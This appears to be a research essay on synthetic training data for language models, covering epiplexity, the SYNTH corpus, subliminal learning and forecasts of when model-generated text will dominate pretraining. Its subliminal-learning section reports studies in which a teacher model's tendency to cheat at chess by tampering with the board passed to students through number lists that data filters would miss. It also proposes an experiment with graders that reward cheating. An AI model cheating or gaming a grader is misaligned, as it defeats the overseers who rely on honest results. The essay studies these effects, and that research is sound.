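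Random sampling doesn't get around this limit. A generator picks its tokens partly at random, so it can write a sentence nobody has written before, but a random choice unconnected to the coin gives no information about how it landed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that developers sample with pseudorandom numbers, which a fixed algorithm computes, so the whole process is deterministic.

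If the model can also use an outside signal V, Y no longer depends on W only through X, and the limit rises to I(X, V; W), the information that X and V together carry about W. Software tests, search results and the rules of Go (in AlphaZero's case) are all such signals.

Developers now put many generators through reinforcement learning, so these models have learned from the results of earlier tests as well as from human writing, and the text they generate reflects both.

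Finally, the theorem compares the output with everything that went into it, including the generator's training data. What another company's generator learned from that data can still be new to the student model.

### Information that a limited learner can use

The theorem doesn't account for how much work it takes to extract information from a text. Vintage Data's essay gives an example from research by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu. Web pages often give two people's birth years but seldom point out when the years match. The essay reports that models with 8 billion parameters failed at this simple inference even after training on a trillion tokens. A generated sentence that states the connection may help a model that hasn't worked it out, even though it adds nothing for a reader who has.

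Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can get from data. Among all programs that can run within a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the learner can find in it. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, is what still looks random to that learner.

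They tested the idea on cellular automata, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Language models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models learned a simple repeating pattern almost at once, and there was little else to learn. With rule 30, the result looked random and the models made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are very short, and a reader with unlimited computing power could work out every final row from the first, yet computation created something learnable under rule 54 and only apparent noise under rule 30.

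Rearranging human data can have a similar effect. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games that people had played online, with each game's data arranged in one of two orders. In the first, the moves came before the final board position, so the model could find the position by following the moves. In the second, the position came first and the model had to infer the moves that led to it. The second order was harder to predict, but the models learned more structure from it, except at small computing budgets. The researchers caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task.

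The closest evidence from ordinary language data is an experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which a generator with no extra human text still produced about half the gain that fresh text did. Synthetic data can therefore teach a model something new without adding new facts. But anything a generator derives from human text is still a consequence of that text, so the data is no less human in origin.

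### Ancestry as well as authorship

The human share under the strict rule measures authorship, or who chose the tokens. A separate measure, human ancestry, could record how much of the content goes back to people through any number of models. Let h be the human-written fraction of a corpus, and let e be the fraction of the synthetic text's content that comes from outside signals such as tests. If A is the human ancestry of the material the generator drew on, both from its training and from its seeds, then the ancestry of the new corpus is

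h + (1 − h) · (1 − e) · A

In the compressed-copy view, e is zero and A is 100%, so the result is always 100%, even when people wrote none of the tokens. If e is 5% and each generation trains only on the output of the one before, ancestry falls to 60% after ten generations. If people write a third of every new corpus, roughly their share in K2-Horizon, ancestry never falls below 91%. With the same human share and e at 50%, it would approach 50%.

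Estimating e is difficult. In the earlier example of a 2,000-bit solution, the verifier supplied six bits, so e would be 0.3%. But those six bits might determine whether the model learns a correct method, so an estimate based on influence could be much higher. A single percentage also doesn't show whether the human content came through the seeds or the generator. An ancestry estimate is more useful if it separates the two and specifies which property it covers, such as facts or style.

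### SYNTH, a corpus grown from Wikipedia

SYNTH is a good test case because models generated its text from human-written seeds. *It's All Training* (2026), by the French company Pleias and several universities, describes it as a fully synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. The seeds contain about 80 million tokens, or roughly one for every 1,000 generated tokens. The share of the corpus written directly by humans is close to zero, apart from any Wikipedia passages that the retrieval exercises quote.

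| Source | Size | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles and other seeds | About 80 million tokens | Subjects and facts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model | 133 million tokens from 81,264 requests | Example questions, answers and reasoning for training the generators |
| Fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-8B | Almost 80 billion tokens | Wording of the corpus |

The paper gives the number of seed articles as 58,698 in one place and 52,183 in another. Most come from a list of 50,000 "vital" articles that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain. The seed data includes all the structured sections of the top 10,000 articles but only the opening summaries of the others, so the volunteers' judgement of importance also affected how much text the models received about each subject.

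The human sources are much harder to trace through the models that generated the data. Gemini is closed, and the examples it generated contain more tokens than the seeds do. The corpus therefore draws on Wikipedia, which is well documented, and on a much larger, mostly unknown body of human writing used to train three other models.

#### Facts from the seeds, behaviour from the generators

Pleias tested whether facts from outside the seeds had reached its largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. It asked the model about 500 subjects from the seed articles and 600 from other Wikipedia articles. The model declined to answer for 20% of the seed subjects and 67% of the others. Of the claims that a judge model could check, 82% were correct for the seed subjects and 62% for the others. A comparable model trained on web text declined to answer for only 7% of the non-seed subjects and was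 right 81% of the time.

The generators had almost certainly seen many of these other articles during their own training, but little of that knowledge seems to have reached the new model. Some of the refusals came from deliberate training by Pleias, since a fifth of the questions in SYNTH called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. That training explains the drop in accuracy less easily. The facts that SYNTH carries over from human writing therefore come mainly from the seeds.

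Human priors about behaviour enter model-generated data mainly through the models that generate it. Pleias trained two 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. The one trained on English Wikipedia couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers until Pleias fine-tuned it, and then scored 26.1% on average. The one trained on SYNTH, a dataset that models generated from seed articles, scored 42.2% without fine-tuning. Wikipedia contains far more human text than SYNTH's seeds, so the quantity of human information can't explain the result. The generators had turned the articles into questions, reasoning and answers, which they had learned to do from other data.

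SYNTH also has a narrower human prior than the web. Pleias acknowledges that its seeds favour what interests English-speaking Wikipedia contributors. About 20% of the corpus is in other languages, but English seeds shaped that part too, and the reasoning is in English even when the question isn't. A model trained on SYNTH may learn Wikipedia's account of a subject in several languages without learning how speakers of those languages talk about it.

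### What else passes from generator to student

Some of the traits a student model inherits are easy to see, such as stock phrases and a loss of variety. Pleias found that a single large model kept producing similar questions even when the instructions changed. The company therefore trained a separate model to write questions and randomly chose settings such as difficulty, type of reader and language for each one. Much of the variety in its SYNTH dataset comes from a list of options the developers wrote.

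A student can also inherit traits from text that seems to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in 2025. In their experiments, a model with some trait, the teacher, produces data unrelated to the trait, and a student trains on it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
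2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

In the original experiments, this worked when the teacher and student shared a base model but failed when they didn't, for example with GPT-4.1 as the teacher and a Qwen model as the student.

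A simplified version of the original explanation shows why a shared starting point should matter. Suppose that both models start with parameters θ and that the trait changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let the matrix J record how each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, one small training step of size η moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

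Δᵀ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Training on the teacher's outputs therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the outputs are about, and usually moves it closer. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer applies.

#### How closely related the models must be

Later results disagree about this limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for three animals. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between different architectures. Across many training set-ups, they counted how often the student was more likely than any control model to name the chosen animal.

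| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Same data order, different starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

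The first four rows are for Pythia, a family of small research models. The medians leave out runs that showed no clear effect, so typical transfer between unrelated models was even weaker than the medians in the table.

Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, though OLMo students showed only 5% to 36%. At least in Pythia, much of the trait had passed through number frequencies, which an analyst could count but nobody would recognise as a love of cats.

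Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the prompt used in training and in 13% with an empty prompt, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they fine-tuned all of Pythia's parameters, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary, though the effect is evidently sensitive to the set-up.

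#### Skills and cheating

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that skills can pass in the same way. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at a computer chess game by tampering with the board. Students trained only on lists of numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. In every case, the teacher and student shared a base model.

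The student may not acquire exactly the same trait as the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, such as a preference for a related colour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most studies use a teacher with a preference for a particular thing, so they can't show whether the student acquired that preference or only became more likely to mention the thing.

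These results matter most when a company trains a model on text from a closely related model, such as another version of the same base model. They matter less for SYNTH, whose models started from scratch and could learn what they needed from the visible text. The results also don't show that a generator's human prior passes to the student intact, because a related student already has most of that prior and the experiments measure only what the researchers added to the teacher.

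### Writing chosen values into the data

Developers can also use generated text to teach a model a particular attitude. Tang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write documents that presented one animal as people's favourite, then fine-tuned small models on them. The models acquired the preference. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues had used the same method in 2024 to teach Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus facts about its own training, and the model then took those facts into account in its behaviour.

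How the documents express the preference also affects how much of it students pick up. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements about the animal from the end of each document to the beginning, the models liked the animal about as much but passed much less of the preference on to students. First-person statements gave the models a stronger preference than third-person statements, but the models passed less of it on. Asking a model about its values would therefore not fully predict what its synthetic data will teach.

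SYNTH also includes caution about uncertain claims, which is closer to a useful value. Symbols in its reasoning mark steps as certain or uncertain. Wikipedia supported 41% of the largest model's claims when symbols of uncertainty dominated, compared with 50% when symbols of certainty did. The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, also used the symbols, but they didn't predict its accuracy. Pleias also trained a 600-million-parameter model with and without the reasoning. The version with it scored 42.6% on a test of truthfulness, and the version without it scored 33.5%. Pleias trained each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

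### The safety argument from imitation

Some researchers think that imitating people makes language models safer. In his 2025 essays *Foom & Doom*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that today's models behave in familiar ways largely because they learned from human text, and that systems trained mainly through rewards wouldn't have this advantage. If he's right, models could rely less on familiar concepts and their reasoning could become harder to read as the human-written share of training data falls.

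David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, expect much the same change but see more to gain from it. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) predicts that agents will learn mostly from their own interactions with the world and may find more efficient ways to think than human language. They acknowledge that such agents could be harder to interpret.

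The argument from imitation depends more on where the ideas in the training data came from than on who wrote the text. Using a model to rephrase a trillion tokens of web text greatly lowers the share strictly counted as human-written but keeps most of the human concepts. Reinforcement learning may add few tokens and still reward methods that no person would use. So the human share of pretraining tokens is, by itself, a poor warning sign that models are losing human priors.

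Reasoning can also become harder to read without any reinforcement learning. SYNTH's developers wanted to fit more steps into fewer tokens, so its reasoning uses arrows and other symbols where a person would write sentences, though someone with a key can still read it. Readability therefore depends on what developers ask their generators to write, as well as on how much human text the model sees.

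The opposing view is that generated data can carry good values better than the raw web does. People's writing includes fraud, cruelty and stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and a developer can leave these out of a synthetic corpus. Pleias taught its models to admit ignorance about Wikipedia subjects, which supports this view to some extent, but it is weak evidence that a model would behave honestly when a lie would earn a reward.

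Subliminal learning is the main reason for doubt, because a generator might also pass on traits that the developer didn't choose. Dubiński and colleagues transmitted a tendency to cheat through lists of numbers, which no filter for bad values would have removed. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also warn that ordinary data checks would miss such a signal, although they found traces of it in the gradients. A developer could reduce the risk by using a generator unrelated to the new model.

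An experiment with four models could help decide between the two views. Two would train on human-written web pages and two on versions of the same pages rewritten by an unrelated model. One model in each pair would also train on documents that express chosen values. All four would then go through the same reinforcement learning, including some tasks with a faulty grader that rewards cheating. Researchers would measure how often each model cheats in situations the documents never mention, and how well people can predict its next action from its reasoning.

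If imitating human text matters more, both models trained on web pages should stay easier to predict and cheat less than the two trained on synthetic text, and the gap should grow with more reinforcement learning. If selected values matter more, the synthetic model with the added documents should cheat less than the plain web model and be at least as easy to predict. All four models might instead change in the same way as reinforcement learning continues, which would mean that the amount of reinforcement learning matters more for safety than who wrote the pretraining text.

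## Forecasting when model-generated data will dominate

Model-generated data could dominate by making up more than half of the pretraining tokens, by using more than half of the training compute, or by influencing a model's behaviour more than human writing does. These milestones fall at different times, and some models have already passed the first.

Model-generated data made up more than half of the pretraining tokens for Microsoft's phi-1.5 in 2023. Its successor phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, used a mixture that included 40% synthetic data and 15% rewritten web pages. But Meta said it used no text from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1, a much larger model from the same year. In 2026, model-generated data made up more than half of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens by the strict count above, and almost exactly half by the lenient one.

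For compute, let h be the human share of pretraining compute and r the compute for reinforcement learning as a fraction of pretraining. If models write all the rollouts, the human share of both stages together is

h / (1 + r)

The human share falls below half when r is greater than 2h − 1. If a developer pretrains only on human text, the share reaches half when reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, which may already be true of Cursor's Composer 1.5. If people wrote 55% of the pretraining text, the share reaches half when reinforcement learning takes only a tenth as much compute as pretraining.

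| Measure | Models | When model-generated data passes half |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | Some small models | 2023 |
| Pretraining tokens, strict rule | K2-Horizon | 2026, by estimate |
| Training compute | Composer 1.5 | Possibly 2026, on Cursor's own claim |
| Tokens or compute | Closed frontier models | Unknown |
| Influence | Any large model | Unknown, because nobody has measured it |

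Model-generated data may never dominate in terms of influence if human text is credited for everything made from it. The rest of this section mostly covers pretraining tokens, the only measure with enough published numbers for a projection.

### How much human text there is

The best-known forecast is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. "Effective" means that the estimate excludes low-quality text and includes the benefit of training on the remaining text several times.

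They started from the size of Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion pages by comparing the number of search results for selected words with how often those words occur in a known collection. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes long:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation that allows for uncertainty in each number and got a somewhat higher median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

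They then assume that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough for training, and that training on it repeatedly is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. With 20% and a factor of four, the effective stock is about 410 trillion tokens. Only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct, so that is all a developer has if it trains on the text once.

### When the stock would run out

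Training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and the largest in 2024 typically had around 10 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, the largest datasets would reach 400 trillion tokens after 4.2 years, in 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection based on computing power. To get the best model for a given amount of training compute, a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, a budget of C operations calls for

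D = √(20C / 6)

tokens. A budget of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which they expected in 2028, gives 410 trillion. Their combined forecast has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Many developers "overtrain": they use a smaller model and more data than they would under this rule, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter, they need √5, or 2.2, times as much data for the same compute, and the stock runs out in 2027. If they use 100 times as many, they need ten times as much data, and the stock runs out in 2025. If developers did not repeat data, the stock would be about a quarter as large and would run out roughly a year and a half sooner.

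Epoch AI had already revised the forecast once. According to its own summary, it predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024, although Fortune (2024) gives the old date as 2026. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality then, roughly half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments showed that models could learn from the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Most of the change therefore came from new findings about what developers could use, and more such findings could change the date again.

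### The forecast against the corpora of 2026

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate. Stanford's 2026 AI Index still mentions the range 2026 to 2032, according to The Living Library.

Reported training corpora have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. The forecast's historical trend implies about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in 2025, including images, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3. Two large open models from early 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, used around 30 trillion each, and K2-Horizon used 22 trillion. Closed laboratories may have used more, but OpenAI's figure of "more than 10 trillion" is only a lower bound.

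Even 40 trillion tokens is only 13% of the estimated stock of 300 trillion, and K2-Horizon's roughly 7 trillion human-written tokens are about 2%. If a developer increased the 7 trillion 2.4-fold every year, it would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2030.

But no developer has the whole indexed web. Common Crawl has about 130 trillion tokens of raw text, or 26 trillion if a fifth is good enough. Website owners are also closing their sites to crawlers. *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025) cites a study of 14,000 web domains that found restrictions of up to 45% in the sources of some datasets. A developer could therefore run short of text it can collect while most of Epoch AI's stock remains unused.

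### Running out is not the same as losing the majority

Synthetic data can dominate a model's training data long before human text runs out, as it did for phi-1.5, because a developer may prefer it. It is also plentiful. OpenAI reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which is about 46 trillion tokens a year, twice the size of K2-Horizon's pretraining corpus.

Human text could also run out before model-generated data becomes the majority. A developer that trained on the entire effective stock of 300 trillion tokens and added 100 trillion synthetic ones would have used all the available human text, but its training data would still be 75% human. It could also stop adding data and spend further compute on larger models, which would leave the human share unchanged. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute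 before progress levelled off.

An exhaustion date is therefore a poor forecast of when synthetic data will become the majority. It marks when one reason for using synthetic data becomes much stronger.

### Gartner's percentages

Many articles repeat a prediction by the consulting company Gartner that 60% of AI training data would be synthetic by 2024. The prediction goes back at least to July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. That date is in the web address of a post by Gartner analyst Andrew White, which appears beneath a notice of IEEE Spectrum's *Are You Still Using Real Data to Train Your AI?* (2022).

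The early wording of Gartner's 60% forecast was broader than the version people now repeat. Aetion's *New Gartner survey suggests synthetic data is the future of data sharing* (2021) gives the figure as 60% of the data used to develop "AI and analytics solutions". The article is about privacy, and the other Gartner predictions it lists include governments using artificial populations to train AI. Tech Brew (2022) repeated the 60% figure and gave purchase records, computer-generated faces and simulated driving videos as examples of synthetic data.

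Gartner (2023) restated the prediction as 60% of "data for AI", up from 1% in 2021, and said the purpose was to simulate reality and future scenarios and to reduce risk. Tech Monitor changed this to most of the data used to train machine learning models. The following March, Fortune (2024) described it as 60% of the data "used to train AI models".

None of these versions of the prediction specifies a unit of measurement or lists the models it covers. If a bank generated a million artificial customer records to test a fraud detector, they would count towards the 60%, but it isn't clear whether one record should weigh as much as a web page. The prediction can't be checked against a language model's token counts, so neither K2-Horizon's 65–68% nor Llama 3.1 shows whether it was right.

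The 75% figure for 2026 is a share of businesses, not of data. SAS's *Why Synthetic Data Is Essential for Your Organization's AI-Driven Future* (2024), which cites a February 2024 Gartner report, gives it as the share of businesses that would be using generative AI to make artificial customer records, compared with under 5% in 2023. All of them could do this and still train their models almost entirely on real records.

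Gartner's longest-range and vaguest forecast, in *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI?* (2022), is that synthetic data will "completely overshadow" real data in AI models by 2030. Its examples are simulated financial markets and cashierless shops, so even if language models are trained mostly on synthetic data by then, it will be for reasons Gartner didn't discuss.

### What executives have said

In January 2025 Elon Musk said that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that this happened "basically last year". He gave no token count. The largest published corpora of 2024 had fewer than 20 trillion tokens, a small fraction of the public text that Epoch AI estimates exists, so his claim is hard to defend if he meant all of it. It might be true of the good text that his company could easily obtain. Rogelberg compares the remark with Epoch AI's forecast but gives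 the forecast range as 2028 to 2032, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that his company would run out of content, but that it should be all right once it passed the "synthetic data event horizon", the point at which a model can write good synthetic data. He gave no date for this, and the experiments with rephrased text suggest that small models had already reached it for some purposes. Ilya Sutskever was also talking about supply when he spoke of having "but one internet", and he did not estimate how much was left.

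All three men know more than outsiders about the data their companies have used. They also had companies to promote, and their remarks aren't detailed enough to serve as forecasts. Rogelberg reports that Villalobos told *Nature* he didn't think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking about data.

### A simple projection

The K2 Team's headline figures provide a starting point. They imply about 12 trillion human-written tokens out of 22 trillion, or 55%, when Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launched K2-Horizon on 3 September 2026, the date in the announcement by MBZUAI (2026). Suppose that later models use the same 12 trillion human tokens while the total doubles every year. The human share after t years is then

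12 / (22 · 2ᵗ)

The human share falls below 50% after a month and a half, in mid-October 2026. It reaches 27% after one year and 14% after two. With the strict estimate of 7 trillion human tokens, it starts at 32% and falls to 16% after a year.

Some evidence supports the assumption that the amount of human text stays constant. *K2 V2*, the model card for the team's previous model, describes a pretraining mixture of about 12 trillion tokens of natural text. K2-Horizon's headline figures imply about the same amount of natural text, so nearly all the growth in training data between the two models came from synthetic data.

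The annual doubling of data is much more doubtful. If developers follow the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, data grows with the square root of compute, so doubling the data every year would require quadrupling the compute every year. And no published corpus has passed 40 trillion tokens since early 2025.

More generally, if human training tokens grow by a factor a each year, the total grows by a factor g, and the human share starts at s, the share after t years is

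s · (a / g)ᵗ

The human share therefore falls only while the total grows faster than the human part, however much synthetic text developers produce.

### Changing the assumptions

The table applies several alternatives to the same starting point. All the inputs after September 2026 are assumptions.

| Assumption | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tokens stay at 12 trillion, total doubles yearly | 55% | 27% | 14% | 7% |
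| Same, starting from 7 trillion human tokens | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| Two passes over 12 trillion human tokens from 2027 | 55% | 55% | 27% | 14% |
| Four passes from 2027 | 55% | Up to 100% | 55% | 27% |
| 6 trillion new human tokens every year | 55% | 41% | 27% | 17% |
| Total grows by 40% a year instead of doubling | 55% | 39% | 28% | 20% |
| Developers aim for 40% human text, with at most four passes | 55% | 40% | 40% | 27% |

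#### More passes

When the total doubles yearly, each doubling of the number of passes delays the decline by one year. Four passes would supply 48 trillion human training tokens, more than the 44-trillion-token run assumed for 2027. However, Tramel estimates that the useful limit for sparse models is closer to two passes, which would delay the decline by only one year.

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points to evidence that ordinary repetition eventually leads to overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Some researchers have responded by working on diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text from left to right. If these models can learn more from each pass through the data, the limit could rise. So far, though, the large open models in the token ledger use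 next-token prediction.

#### Licensed and private text

To keep the human share at 50% while the total doubles, a developer would need 10 trillion more human tokens in the first year and 22 trillion more in the second. Paying people to write them looks unrealistic. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. On the same assumptions, writing 10 trillion tokens in a year would take more than a million people.

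Private text already exists in much larger amounts. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook held about 100 trillion tokens and Twitter about 17 trillion, and that all closed platforms and messaging services could raise the total stock to 3,000 trillion. Using all of it would delay the exhaustion of human text by about a year and a half. They doubt that anyone could use it all, because rival companies own the data, users never agreed to this use, and the quality is probably low. The average post in their Twitter estimate is seven tokens long. But a single company with its own platform could add several trillion human tokens to its corpus without buying any, and its human share would then be quite different from an open developer's.

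#### Better data efficiency

Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly by making better use of data, so developers could reach their goals with fewer new tokens. If the total grew by only 40% a year, the human share would be 39% after one year instead of 27%.

This path depends on what developers do with the savings. They could drop the least useful synthetic text, which would raise the human share, or keep adding data to get a better model. *RePro* (2025) notes that filtering often discards much of the web text developers have collected. Recycling some of it by rephrasing would lower the strict human share but could raise the lenient one.

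#### Larger models and web text

The K2 Team predicts that web text will help larger models more than smaller ones, which gives developers a reason to stop the decline in the share of human text. The last row of the table assumes they aim for 40% human text. This takes about one and a half passes over the 12 trillion tokens in 2027 and three in 2028. By 2029 it would take almost six, so the limit of four passes lowers the share to 27%.

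The preference could therefore delay the decline for about two years, but not indefinitely if totals keep doubling. The prediction behind it was also extrapolated from small models.

Slower growth in the total fits the published corpora best of the paths in the table. On that path, a comparable open model in September 2027 would have a human share of around 40% on headline figures and about 23% by the strict count. More repetition would raise both figures. The share could be far higher for a closed developer with a large private collection, and lower for one that relies heavily on its own older models.

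### Observations that would decide between the paths

| Path | Would support it | Would count against it | Check by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat human text, doubling totals | An open corpus above 40 trillion tokens with about 12 trillion declared human | New open corpora mostly still below 30 trillion | September 2027 |
| Epoch AI's historical growth trend | A published run above 100 trillion tokens | Nothing above 100 trillion, when the trend implies over 300 trillion | End of 2028 |
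| More passes | A large model that keeps improving after four passes over human text | Large models that stop improving after two | End of 2027 |
| Licensed or private text | A developer reports several trillion tokens from such sources | Reported collections remain in the billions | End of 2028 |
| Better data efficiency | Leading models use fewer tokens than their predecessors | Totals keep doubling | September 2028 |
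| Web text pays off at scale | A web-heavy mixture wins a direct test above 30 billion parameters | An instruction-heavy mixture wins the same test | End of 2027 |

If the closed laboratories publish no figures, that would be weak evidence in every row, since a company can train on 100 trillion tokens without disclosing it. The EU summaries for older models, due by 2 August 2027, won't give the shares of human-written and model-generated data either.

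Questions on forecasting platforms have the same problem. "Will most AI training data be synthetic by 2028?" has no answer until someone specifies the unit, the models and whether rephrased pages count as synthetic. A workable version might ask whether, before 1 January 2028, the developer of one of the five highest-scoring models on a named index will publish figures showing that models wrote more than half of its pretraining tokens, including rephrased pages. Forecasters could reasonably give this a low probability even if they were nearly certain that models had written more than half of the tokens, because they would mainly doubt that the developer would publish the figures.
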